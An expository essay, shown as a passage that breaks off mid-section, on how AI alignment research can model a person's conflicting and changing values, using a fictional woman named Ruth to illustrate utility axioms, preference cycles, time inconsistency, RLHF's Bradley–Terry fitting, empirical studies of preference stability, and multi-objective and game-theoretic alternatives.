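# Modelling Inconsistent and Changing Human Values with Several Objectives and Games

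## What a single fixed utility function assumes about a person

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Economists use utility functions to predict what people buy and save. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably act in accordance with human values, use them to represent what a system should bring about for the person it serves. Researchers usually assume that each person has a single utility function that doesn't change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this practice to rational choice theory, the tradition in economics that explains behaviour as the pursuit of preferences.

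People fit this assumption imperfectly because their preferences conflict, depend on how options are presented, and change over the years. Theorists have therefore tried modelling a person with several functions at once, or as a game between the person's parts or successive stages. An ordinary example shows what a single function requires of a person, and so what these models have to fix. Ruth is in her fifties and cares about her health, pleasure and loyalty to her family. She has raised blood sugar, which worries her doctor, she loves food, and her elderly parents expect her on Sundays.

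### What the function requires

A utility function assumes completeness, which means that for any two options A and B, Ruth finds A at least as good as B, B at least as good as A, or both. This follows because the function gives each option a number, and of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other. But suppose Ruth must choose between moving close to her parents and staying in the town where she has her friends and her swimming club. She may find neither option better and still deny that they are equally good. If they were equal, a small bonus on one side, such as a slightly cheaper flat near her parents, would make that side better, but Ruth still finds neither better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such a pair a preferential gap.

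The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps that close with more thought, gaps that could close in several different ways, and gaps that no reflection would close, such as a comparison between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. A record of Ruth's behaviour doesn't show which kind of gap she faced, because in the end she either moves or stays. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that behavioural data rarely distinguish incommensurability (the lack of any common scale) from equality or uncertainty.

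Transitivity requires that if Ruth finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C. It rules out preference cycles. Here are three plans for a Sunday, with a score for each thing she cares about:

| Plan | Health | Pleasure | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hike with friends | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Restaurant with her sister | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Plain lunch at her parents' house | 2 | 1 | 3 |

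Suppose that Ruth does not notice a difference of one point but acts on a difference of two. She then prefers the hike to the restaurant, because only the gap in health is large enough to notice. She prefers the restaurant to her parents' lunch for the pleasure, and her parents' lunch to the hike for the sake of family. No utility function can describe these preferences, because it would have to score the hike above the restaurant, the restaurant above the lunch, and the lunch above the hike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case with the same structure, the philosopher Schumm's example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments. Ruth can have these preferences even if she is clear about each standard, because she compares plans two at a time and overlooks small differences.

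The third condition is menu independence, which theorists call property alpha. If Ruth picks an option from a menu, she must still pick it when other options are removed. She breaks this condition at her mother's table, where she takes the last slice of cake if there is also a fruit tart, but politely takes nothing if the slice is the only dessert left. A single utility function can still fit her choices perfectly if it treats "the last dessert" and "one of two desserts" as different outcomes. But with fine enough descriptions, some function fits any behaviour at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the extreme case of a function that awards a score of one to exactly the sequence of actions the person took. Such a function can't predict what the person will do next.

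Choices under risk bring in two further conditions. Independence, which concerns lotteries rather than menus, requires that if Ruth prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. Continuity requires that if she ranks three outcomes from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person chooses as if she maximised the expected value of a utility function if and only if her preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.

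A single fixed utility function ranks a person's options once, so it assumes that she keeps to her plans unless she learns something new. On Sunday evening Ruth decides to swim before work on Friday. On Friday at six she prefers to stay in bed, although she knew on Sunday that it would be dark and the water cold. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention an example of this time inconsistency with money: many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

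### Conflict, change, information and slips

A person can make different choices on different days and still have a single fixed utility function. For example, Ruth orders salad in the canteen on Monday and cake on Thursday. There are four different explanations for these two orders.

Ruth may be in conflict. She wanted both the health and the pleasure on both days, and a colleague's birthday led her to choose the cake on Thursday. Or her preferences may have changed, so that she now cares less about her health and would order cake next Monday too. Or her doctor may have phoned on Wednesday with a normal test result, in which case her values are the same and only her beliefs about what cake will do to her have changed. In Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model of such cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth's ranking of fully described possible worlds stays fixed, while new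 information changes the probabilities of those worlds and therefore the average value of eating cake. Finally, she may have picked up the wrong plate by mistake.

A single fixed function can account for the doctor's call if beliefs are updated, and for the wrong plate if some noise is added. Conflict, as in the Sunday plans, can produce choices that no single function fits, and if Ruth's values have changed, the function she had on Monday no longer describes her. Two canteen orders are not enough to determine which explanation is true. More observations help somewhat, because random slips should become rarer when more is at stake and should not all lean in the same direction. Framing effects and loss aversion do push people repeatedly in one direction, which is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that adding noise to a single function still misdescribes people. Inconsistency, in the strict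 sense, is a pattern of choice that no single fixed function can produce, even with an allowance for random slips.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising are all compatible with stable preferences, and that only information, prices and incomes change. They persuaded most economists to stop discussing preference change. Their claim looks too strong. Models that explain change through beliefs alone must satisfy tight constraints, so they cannot account for every observed change. It would also be strange to say that an adult who no longer enjoys her childhood games has merely learned more facts about them.

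### Choices that unfold over time

AI researchers usually state these ideas in the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

Their standard description of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. For Ruth, a state might record her blood sugar, the day of the week and how tired she is, and the actions might be to swim or to sleep.

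A reward function gives a number to each state and action, and the value of a whole course of events is the sum of those numbers. This assumes more about Ruth than a utility function does. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a function can express a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and a fifth. The fifth is, roughly, that putting the same event before two possible futures may shrink the preference between them by some factor but may not change it in any other way. Ruth violates this condition because she allows herself cake at Saturday's party or at Sunday's lunch but not at both, so eating cake on Saturday reverses her preference about cake on Sunday. The remedy is for Sunday's state to record whether she ate cake on Saturday. Promises must be recorded too, because a reward function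 cannot reflect that Ruth has broken her word to her father unless the state still includes the fact that she gave it.

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "Swim on weekdays unless ill, and on Sundays eat what Mother serves." Lattimore and Hutter define policies over entire histories, but in an MDP the present state contains everything relevant, so a policy only needs to map states to actions. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

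That total usually gives less weight to later rewards. Under exponential discounting, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting by this formula never reverses a plan. With γ = 0.99 per day, choosing between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days means comparing 100 × 0.99³⁰ with 110 × 0.99³¹. Dividing both by 0.99³⁰ cancels the shared 30-day delay and leaves 100 against 108.9, the same comparison Ruth will face on the thirtieth day.

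Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that exponential discounting is the only form with this property among rules that weight a reward by its delay alone. Lattimore and Hutter show that, in general, a person's plans stay consistent over time if and only if her later weights are her original weights multiplied by a constant. Someone who gives full weight to every day up to a fixed date, and none to any day after it, is therefore also consistent, because her weights depend on the calendar date, not the delay. Hyperbolic discounting, under which impatience falls as the delay grows, depends on delay alone and produces reversals like Ruth's.

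Reversals can leave an agent with nothing, as one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples shows. The agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the step after that, and so on. If it looks only one step ahead, it always plans to collect at the next step, then finds that waiting one more step would bring a larger reward, so it never collects anything. Still, this does not make exponential discounting an accurate description of people or a requirement of rationality. Paul Samuelson, who introduced the formula in 1937, stressed "the arbitrariness of these assumptions", as *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) notes.

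### Learning the function from choices

So far, Ruth's utility function has been given, but an AI system that is to serve her has to learn it. There are two main methods. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that she acts to collect roughly as much reward as she can, and searches for a reward function that would make her observed actions probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two model outputs, and developers fit a reward function to these choices, then train the model to produce outputs with high reward.

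Both methods need a link between scores and choices that tolerates mistakes. The most common link makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β set to 1 this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

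The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Since differences add up, a person who picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often, must pick A over C 88 per cent of the time. The formula therefore cannot represent a cycle. If Ruth reported each step of her Sunday cycle nine times out of ten, the best-fitting scores for the three plans would all be equal, and the fitted model would give each plan a 50 per cent chance in every pair, as if she had no preference among them.

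Gaps in a person's preferences disappear even earlier, when the data is collected. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who supply comparisons generally have to state a preference and are not allowed to answer that they cannot compare the options.

### Several objectives, or a game

One family of replacements keeps the columns of Ruth's table separate by describing her with several objectives. Each objective scores outcomes by one standard, and the model need not rank two plans when the standards disagree. *The Specification Trap* (2025) calls this the standard technical response to Isaiah Berlin's claim that liberty, equality, mercy and other fundamental values have no common measure. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof by Miura that reward functions with several dimensions can express strictly more than reward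 functions with one, though the extra expressiveness always requires violating at least one of the five conditions.

The other family treats Ruth as several decision-makers and takes its tools from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose that weekday Ruth and weekend Ruth each settle on a habit, and neither can bind the other. Each enjoys her own indulgence, and each benefits from the other's restraint. In the table, weekday Ruth's payoff comes first:

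| | Weekend Ruth holds back | Weekend Ruth indulges |
|---|---|---|
| **Weekday Ruth holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Weekday Ruth indulges** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The only equilibrium here is for both Ruths to indulge, since either would drop from 2 to 1 by holding back alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either Ruth could raise her payoff from 3 to 4 by indulging.

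The players in such models may be selves, each in charge of one period of a life, or subagents, which are motives such as appetite and conscience that are present together and compete over the same decision. In either case, the game can produce behaviour that the several-objectives model cannot, if that model assumes that Ruth picks whatever scores highest on some weighting of her objectives. The game ends in mutual indulgence, although both Ruths would be better off if both held back. No positive weights on their two payoffs would select that outcome, because mutual restraint would always score higher.

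## How much people's choices and values conflict and change

Ruth is fictional, so her cycles and broken plans show only that a person could choose this way. To learn how often people do, psychologists and economists ask the same person the same question more than once. A changed answer may come from conflicting values, a change in preferences, new information or a mistake, and few experiments can tell all four apart.

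### The same question, days apart

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants read eight facts about each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any past violent crimes. They saw 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions that were on average about two days apart. The results below cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

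Six pairs came back twice in every session, with the patients and the facts in a new order so that participants would not remember them. For each of these pairs, a participant's response stability is the share of times she gave her most frequent answer. If she sees a pair ten times and picks the same patient eight times, her stability is 80 per cent. Stability cannot fall below 50 per cent. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair.

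Participants' answers were most stable on the two pairs where seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and changed more often where the facts were evenly split. Keswani and colleagues also measured how hard each pair was for each participant. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the participant's answers on the other pairs to estimate a weight for each fact, then compared the two patients' total scores. Answers were less stable when the totals were closer. Stability was also lower among participants who took more facts into account, and somewhat lower among those who took longer to answer.

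Keswani and colleagues conclude from these links that the changed answers are not just random noise. But a single fixed utility function with some noise can account for the results so far. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, slips are more likely when two scores are close, so a person whose values never change would show the same link with difficulty.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier and smaller experiment in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. In the second study, participants gave their usual answer 99 per cent of the time on pairs that nearly everyone judged alike, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to a repeated pair. Accidental choices explain little of this, because participants had to confirm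 every choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. On the controversial pairs, participants also took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one, in one case 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1, which looks more like difficulty deciding than carelessness.

### Whether the rule behind the answers changes

Both teams also looked for changes in how people decide by fitting a separate model to each session and checking whether the models for one person agree. Disagreement alone is weak evidence of a change, because sixty answers is a small sample and two models may differ because neither captures the person's rule exactly.

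Boerstler and colleagues therefore simulated a chooser who always follows the same rule. In the second study, this chooser gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, broke ties by the number of elderly dependents, and so on down a fixed list. Models fitted to different sessions agreed on 89 per cent of all possible pairs for the simulated chooser and 80 per cent for real participants. So about 11 of the 20 points of disagreement for real participants would arise even with a constant rule, and about 9 need some other explanation. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap as evidence that people change their decision rule between sessions. However, their simulated chooser also never makes mistakes in applying its rule, so the 9 points include ordinary noise. A simulated chooser with a fixed rule and a realistic error rate would have been a better comparison.

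They also found that models of the same participant agreed with each other only about six points more often than models of different people did. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people drew on all of each person's sessions, which made those models more accurate and so raised their agreement.

Keswani and colleagues call their version of this measure model stability. For each session, they fitted a logistic model, which turns weighted facts into a probability of choosing each patient. They compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs and corrected for chance agreement. Models agreed less when their sessions were further apart. The correlation was small (−0.12), but it is harder to attribute to noise, because random slips would disturb two sessions a day apart as much as two sessions a week apart. Growing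 tiredness or practice could still produce it.

They then divided participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | Participants | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the most important fact |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started out using more facts |
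| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most facts, and shifted their weights most |

A median split puts half the participants in the unstable category on each measure whatever their behaviour, so we can't tell from the group sizes how common instability is. The shift of weights in the last group is also ambiguous. The measure adds up the squared changes between sessions, so it can only grow, and it grows whether someone is answering erratically or revising her values. The last group also answered faster than the third, which may mean that its members thought less about each pair.

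In the first two groups, participants who come to rely on one fact may have worked out what matters to them, or they may be tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues accept both explanations as possible and say that choices alone cannot settle which is right, because nobody recorded why the participants changed. An AI system should follow the later answers if they reflect deliberation, but perhaps the earlier ones if the later ones reflect fatigue. The study was also short, since even participants who completed all five sessions took only about eight days. They were members of the public making decisions about hypothetical patients.

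The instability made participants harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network on each participant's answers, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on everyone's pooled answers. The personal networks that used Bradley–Terry scoring had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The difference was only 5 points for GPT-2, but it made more errors than the personal networks in every group.

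No model can predict random answers, so higher error alone does not show that a participant's values changed. The researchers found stronger evidence by training a personal network on one session and testing it on the later ones. For the least stable group, errors became more frequent as the gap between the training and test sessions grew. This trend was clear when they trained on the first, third or fourth session and just short of statistical significance for the second. Whatever the cause, data from a single session went out of date within days for these participants.

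### Cycles that disappear on closer analysis

One fixed function plus noise can explain changed answers but not a persistent preference cycle, which is why psychologists and economists have so often cited an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969. Tversky used five gambles, in which a higher chance of winning went with a smaller prize. In 2007 dollars, they ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. As with Ruth's Sunday plans, someone may overlook the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but choose the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last.

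Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed most prone to cyclical preferences, and had each of them choose 20 times between each pair of gambles. He counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time. By that standard, some of them had cyclical preferences.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that such majorities can form a cycle even if the person's preferences never do. Suppose that Ruth's ranking of her three plans depends on her mood, and that each of these moods is equally common:

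- hike, restaurant, parents' lunch
- restaurant, parents' lunch, hike
- parents' lunch, hike, restaurant

She then chooses the hike over the restaurant, the restaurant over the lunch, and the lunch over the hike, each two times in three. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though her ranking on any given Sunday is transitive.

To test for real cycles, Regenwetter and colleagues ask whether any mixture of transitive rankings could have produced a person's choices. If so, the choices must satisfy the following inequality for every three options:

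P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

If Ruth ranks A above B on 90 per cent of occasions and B above C on 90 per cent, then she ranks them in the order A, B, C on at least 80 per cent of occasions, and so must choose A over C at least that often. The three moods above are just within the limit of 1, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If Ruth followed each step of her cycle nine times out of ten, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, and no mixture of moods could explain her choices.

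Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one of these inequalities, but chance could plausibly explain the violations of all but one of them. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 tests showed a significant violation, both by the same student. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about three. The test was reasonably sensitive, detecting 77 per cent of the violations that the researchers simulated. They also tested 107 earlier data sets that pooled many people's answers, including some from Kenneth May's 1954 experiment (described in the next section), and found only four significant violations.

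Cycles therefore appear to be much rarer than the fame of Tversky's experiment suggests, but the dispute is not fully settled. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, note that early replications agreed with Tversky's result and later ones cast doubt on it. They fit the results of six replications with a model that allows for both transitive and intransitive choosers. Regenwetter and colleagues also concede that a mixture of cyclical preferences might fit their data. Participants had no way to report indifference or a preferential gap.

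Even if Regenwetter and colleagues are right, their result does not restore the single fixed utility function. They explain the varying choices by supposing that a person has a coherent ranking each time she chooses, but not always the same one. They do not treat the variation as error because people often choose each of two gambles about half the time, and a theory that needs error rates close to 50 per cent explains very little.

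### Three properties behind a broken plan

Experiments on time inconsistency have a similar problem of interpretation. Researchers typically ask people, on a single day, to make two choices between sums like the earlier $100 and $110, once with the smaller sum available now and once with both sums delayed by a further month. If people choose the smaller sum only when it is available now, researchers often infer that they will abandon their plan to wait for the larger one when the month is up, but these experiments don't observe whether they do.

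Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties that this inference conflates. A person's preferences are stationary if her choice between two payments depends only on the amounts and the time between them, not on how far off both are. They are time invariant if she would answer the same question the same way on any day, with delays counted from that day. They are time consistent if she ranks two payments on fixed dates the same way whenever she considers them. Any two of these properties imply the third. If her choices on a single day reverse when both payments are delayed equally, she violates stationarity, but this predicts that she will break her plan only if her preferences are also time invariant.

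Suppose researchers ask Ruth for the smallest payment that would make her wait a week longer instead of taking $100. They ask about this week and about a date four weeks away, and return in four weeks to ask again. Her answers could follow any of these patterns:

| Today, about this week | Today, about week 4 | In week 4, about that week | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
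| $102 | $102 | $102 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $106 | $102 | $102 | No | No | Yes |
| $106 | $102 | $106 | No | Yes | No |
| $102 | $102 | $106 | Yes | No | No |

The second row might describe Ruth in a week when she has a large bill to pay. She needs cash now, does not expect to need it in four weeks, and turns out to be right. The third row is the familiar case of someone who is always impatient about the present. In the fourth row, Ruth's choices on the first day look regular, but she still abandons her plan.

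Halevy asked first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia questions of this kind, with real payments, and analysed 117 students in a main experiment and 59 in a second one with different incentives. At least half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences, as did about half of the time-inconsistent students. A survey on a single day would thus have wrongly suggested that about a quarter of the consistent students were inconsistent, and missed about half of the students who were.

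Halevy's design shows which property fails, but not why. He mentions that a student may not foresee how much she will need money in week 4. If she then takes the cash, she is responding to new information about her finances, which isn't time inconsistency in the strict sense. His figure for inconsistent students may therefore include some whose values and plans were consistent.

### What happens over years

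Days or weeks are too short to show whether people's values change. Psychologists study this with questionnaires about basic values, which are broad aims such as security, power or independence. They usually report rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores at two times. It is high if the people who cared most about security at first are still the ones who care most about it later, even if everyone now cares about it more.

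Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 adults aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their priorities highly stable. The exception was the value women placed on conservation (security, tradition and conformity), whose stability peaked at about age 50 and then declined. Young people's values change more. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, questioned 270 people in their twenties three times at four-year intervals and found an average correlation of 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports correlations over three years ranging from 0.30 for acting independently to 0.56 for obeying rules.

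None of these correlations separates real change from noise, because careless answers and passing moods also lower a correlation. If the questionnaire is equally reliable both times, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by that reliability. With a reliability of 0.8, for example, an observed correlation of 0.69 would mean a true correlation of about 0.86, and so considerably less change than 0.69 suggests.

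The direction of the changes is better evidence that some of them are real. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *The structure of intraindividual value change* reports four longitudinal studies in which people who came to care more about one value also came to care slightly more about its neighbours and less about its opposites. Independent mistakes on each question would not produce this pattern, although a passing mood that affected several related answers might. The pattern also suggests that conflict and change are connected, because a person who comes to care more about one value tends to care less about those that compete with it.

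### Whether people expect to change

People may not foresee these changes in themselves. In *The end of history illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, or would change in the next ten. They compared the predictions of people at each age with the memories of people ten years older (18-year-olds with 28-year-olds, for example), as the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours explains in *We change more than we expect*. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years younger predicted.

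The obvious weakness is that this evidence relies on people's memories of how much they changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that there was no data on actual change. If 28-year-olds exaggerate how different they were at 18, the gap between remembered and predicted change appears even if 18-year-olds predict perfectly well. Someone may also expect to change without knowing in which direction, so she may sensibly give her present score when asked to guess her future one.

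Studies that follow the same people for years can compare their predictions with what happens. Busseri and Harris (2020) report that in such a sample of American adults, most people either predicted their future life satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied that this analysis compares averages. If one person's satisfaction rises by two points and another's falls by two, the average stays the same although both have changed. Busseri and Harris answered that one side was measuring the direction of change and the other its size regardless of direction.

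Random errors in reported satisfaction affect the two measures differently. If only the size of a change counts, someone whose satisfaction stays the same but who reports a 6 one year and an 8 another is recorded as changing by two points. This measure therefore makes people look more changeable than they are, and more mistaken when they predict stability. Averaging rises and falls tends to cancel out both these errors and real changes in opposite directions. Life satisfaction is also not a value, so even if we knew how well people predict it, we still wouldn't know whether Ruth, in her fifties, can tell what she will care about in her sixties.

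## Representing conflicting values as several objectives

Ruth's preferences among her three Sunday plans formed a cycle because she overlooked small differences. She can also form a cycle while noticing every difference, if she prefers whichever plan wins on more of the three things she cares about. Her scores rank the plans like this:

| | Health | Pleasure | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | Hike | Restaurant | Parents' lunch |
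| **Second** | Parents' lunch | Hike | Restaurant |
| **Third** | Restaurant | Parents' lunch | Hike |

The hike beats her parents' lunch on health and pleasure. The lunch beats the restaurant on health and family, and the restaurant beats the hike on pleasure and family. Each objective gives a transitive ranking, but preferring whichever option wins on most objectives gives a cycle. Nurmi's *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption* constructs the same cycle for someone comparing three universities by publications, teaching and influence outside academia. The decision theorist Fishburn traces the pattern to Condorcet, who described it for three voters in 1785. Arrow's theorem later extended the difficulty beyond majority voting.

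This cycle runs in the opposite direction from the earlier one. When Ruth ignored differences of one point, she preferred the hike to the restaurant. Now she prefers the restaurant to the hike, although the scores are the same. Both cycles fit the idea behind the additive difference model, which Fishburn lists among the models that allow cycles. In a simple version, a person prefers A to B if

f(a₁ − b₁) + f(a₂ − b₂) + f(a₃ − b₃) > 0

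where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are A's scores on the three objectives, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are B's, and f converts a difference in scores into the strength of a reason. Between the hike and the restaurant, the differences are +2, −1 and −1. If f cubes each difference, large differences count for more than their share, and the sum is 8 − 1 − 1 = 6, so Ruth prefers the hike. If f takes the cube root, large differences count for less, and the sum is about 1.26 − 1 − 1 = −0.74, so she prefers the restaurant. The other two pairs have the same differences in another order, so each version of f produces a complete cycle. If f leaves the differences as they are, all three plans tie. Knowing Ruth's objectives, and even her exact scores, is therefore not enough to predict her choices without knowing how she combines them.

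### May's experiment on choosing a partner

The mathematician Kenneth May looked for such cycles in real people. He asked 62 college students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

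X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth. Choosing whichever option wins on more criteria therefore produces a cycle, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (2018) reports that a significant portion of the students gave this same cycle. *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) concludes that in many economic situations utility theory cannot describe people's preferences "even to an approximation".

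The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A student who thinks mostly about intelligence in one comparison and mostly about looks in the next can produce a cycle without having a lasting cyclical preference. Regenwetter and colleagues raised a similar objection to Tversky's experiment with gambles. Repeated choices help distinguish these shifts in attention from a lasting cyclical preference. *Transitive Mate Preferences* reports an experiment in which participants chose repeatedly between potential romantic partners. The researchers compared four models that require transitivity with four that allow cycles. The transitive models fitted the choices better overall, and individual participants rarely showed cycles.

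Cycles are easier to find when researchers design the options to produce them. Consider three independent lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

- A pays $2, $4 or $9
- B pays $1, $6 or $8
- C pays $3, $5 or $7

All three pay $5 on average. But A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations of prizes, and B pays more than C, and C more than A, just as often. Someone who prefers the lottery more likely to pay the larger prize therefore has a preference cycle. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) built lotteries around this paradox and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they considered explanations based on transitive preferences and chance. So some people seem to combine considerations in a way that produces cycles, though perhaps not often when they choose a partner.

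### Ranking options only when every objective agrees

Majority voting among three objectives ranks every pair of Ruth's Sunday plans, but the rankings form a cycle. The unanimity rule ranks one option above another only if every objective scores it at least as high. This rule ranks fewer pairs, but its rankings never form a cycle, because if every objective scores A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then every objective scores A at least as high as C. It gives no ranking of Ruth's plans, because each plan beats each of the others on at least one objective.

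Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved which preferences among lotteries fit this rule. Let U be a set of utility functions, and let E_p(u) be the expected value of the utility function u under lottery p. The set represents a person's preferences if, for all lotteries p and q,

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

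The theorem is that such a set exists if and only if the person's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity, which are the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions minus completeness. The proof uses a slightly stronger form of continuity than some versions of the theory, and requires the possible prizes to form a compact space, as any finite list of prizes does. Dubra and colleagues note that von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested that a theory without completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not develop such a theory.

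Ruth's decision whether to move near her parents shows how the rule works. Suppose that she has two objectives, one for her family and one for her own life in town, with her friends and her swimming club:

| Option | Family | Own life |
|---|---|---|
| Move near her parents | 8 | 3 |
| Stay in town | 4 | 7 |
| Move near her parents, to a cheaper flat | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Move to a village halfway | 5 | 4 |

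Compared with staying, moving near her parents scores four points higher for her family and four points lower for her own life, so the rule doesn't rank the two options. A coin flip between them has expected scores of 6 and 5, so the rule doesn't rank it against either option. The rule does rank the cheaper flat above the more expensive one, and the coin flip above the village, because each is better on both objectives.

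The cheaper flat also shows why a small improvement need not settle a choice. It improves the move by half a point on each objective, but moving is four points behind staying on Ruth's own life, and an improvement would have to close that whole gap to make moving better. If moving and staying had been equally good on both objectives, half a point would have decided the matter. In general, improving one of two unranked options settles the choice only if the improvement closes the gap on every objective where that option is behind.

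A single utility function can respect all the rankings Ruth has, but it adds others. The economist Robert Aumann looked for functions of this kind in 1962. One example is the sum of Ruth's two scores, which gives the cheaper flat 12, moving and staying 11 each, and the village 9. The sum correctly puts the cheaper flat above the more expensive one. But it also makes moving and staying equal and puts the cheaper flat above staying, although Ruth has no such preferences. Dubra and colleagues point out that nobody can reconstruct the original incomplete preferences from such a function alone.

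Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. Multiplying an objective by a positive number, adding a constant to it, or including a new objective that is a positively weighted sum of the old ones leaves the preferences unchanged. Ruth's unanimous rankings therefore don't reveal how much weight she gives to her family. They also don't reveal how many motives she has, because a third motive that combined the other two in this way would leave every ranking unchanged.

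*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to an AI system that learns from her choices. She may pick at random, and so choose differently when she sees the same pair again. This may explain some of the changed answers in the kidney experiments, since participants had to choose one patient in every pair.

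### Levi's rule for an unresolved conflict

The unanimity rule doesn't determine which of several unranked options Ruth should take. She could allow herself any option that no other option beats on both objectives. If she can choose between moving to the more expensive flat, staying where she is and moving to the village, this rule allows all three.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule in *Hard Choices* (1986). Under his rule, a person may choose an option only if it is best under at least one way of weighing her objectives that she has not ruled out. Suppose that Ruth has not ruled out any weighting, and let w be the weight on her family, between 0 and 1. The options then score:

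- moving near her parents: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w
- staying in town: 4w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 3w
- moving to the village: 5w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + w

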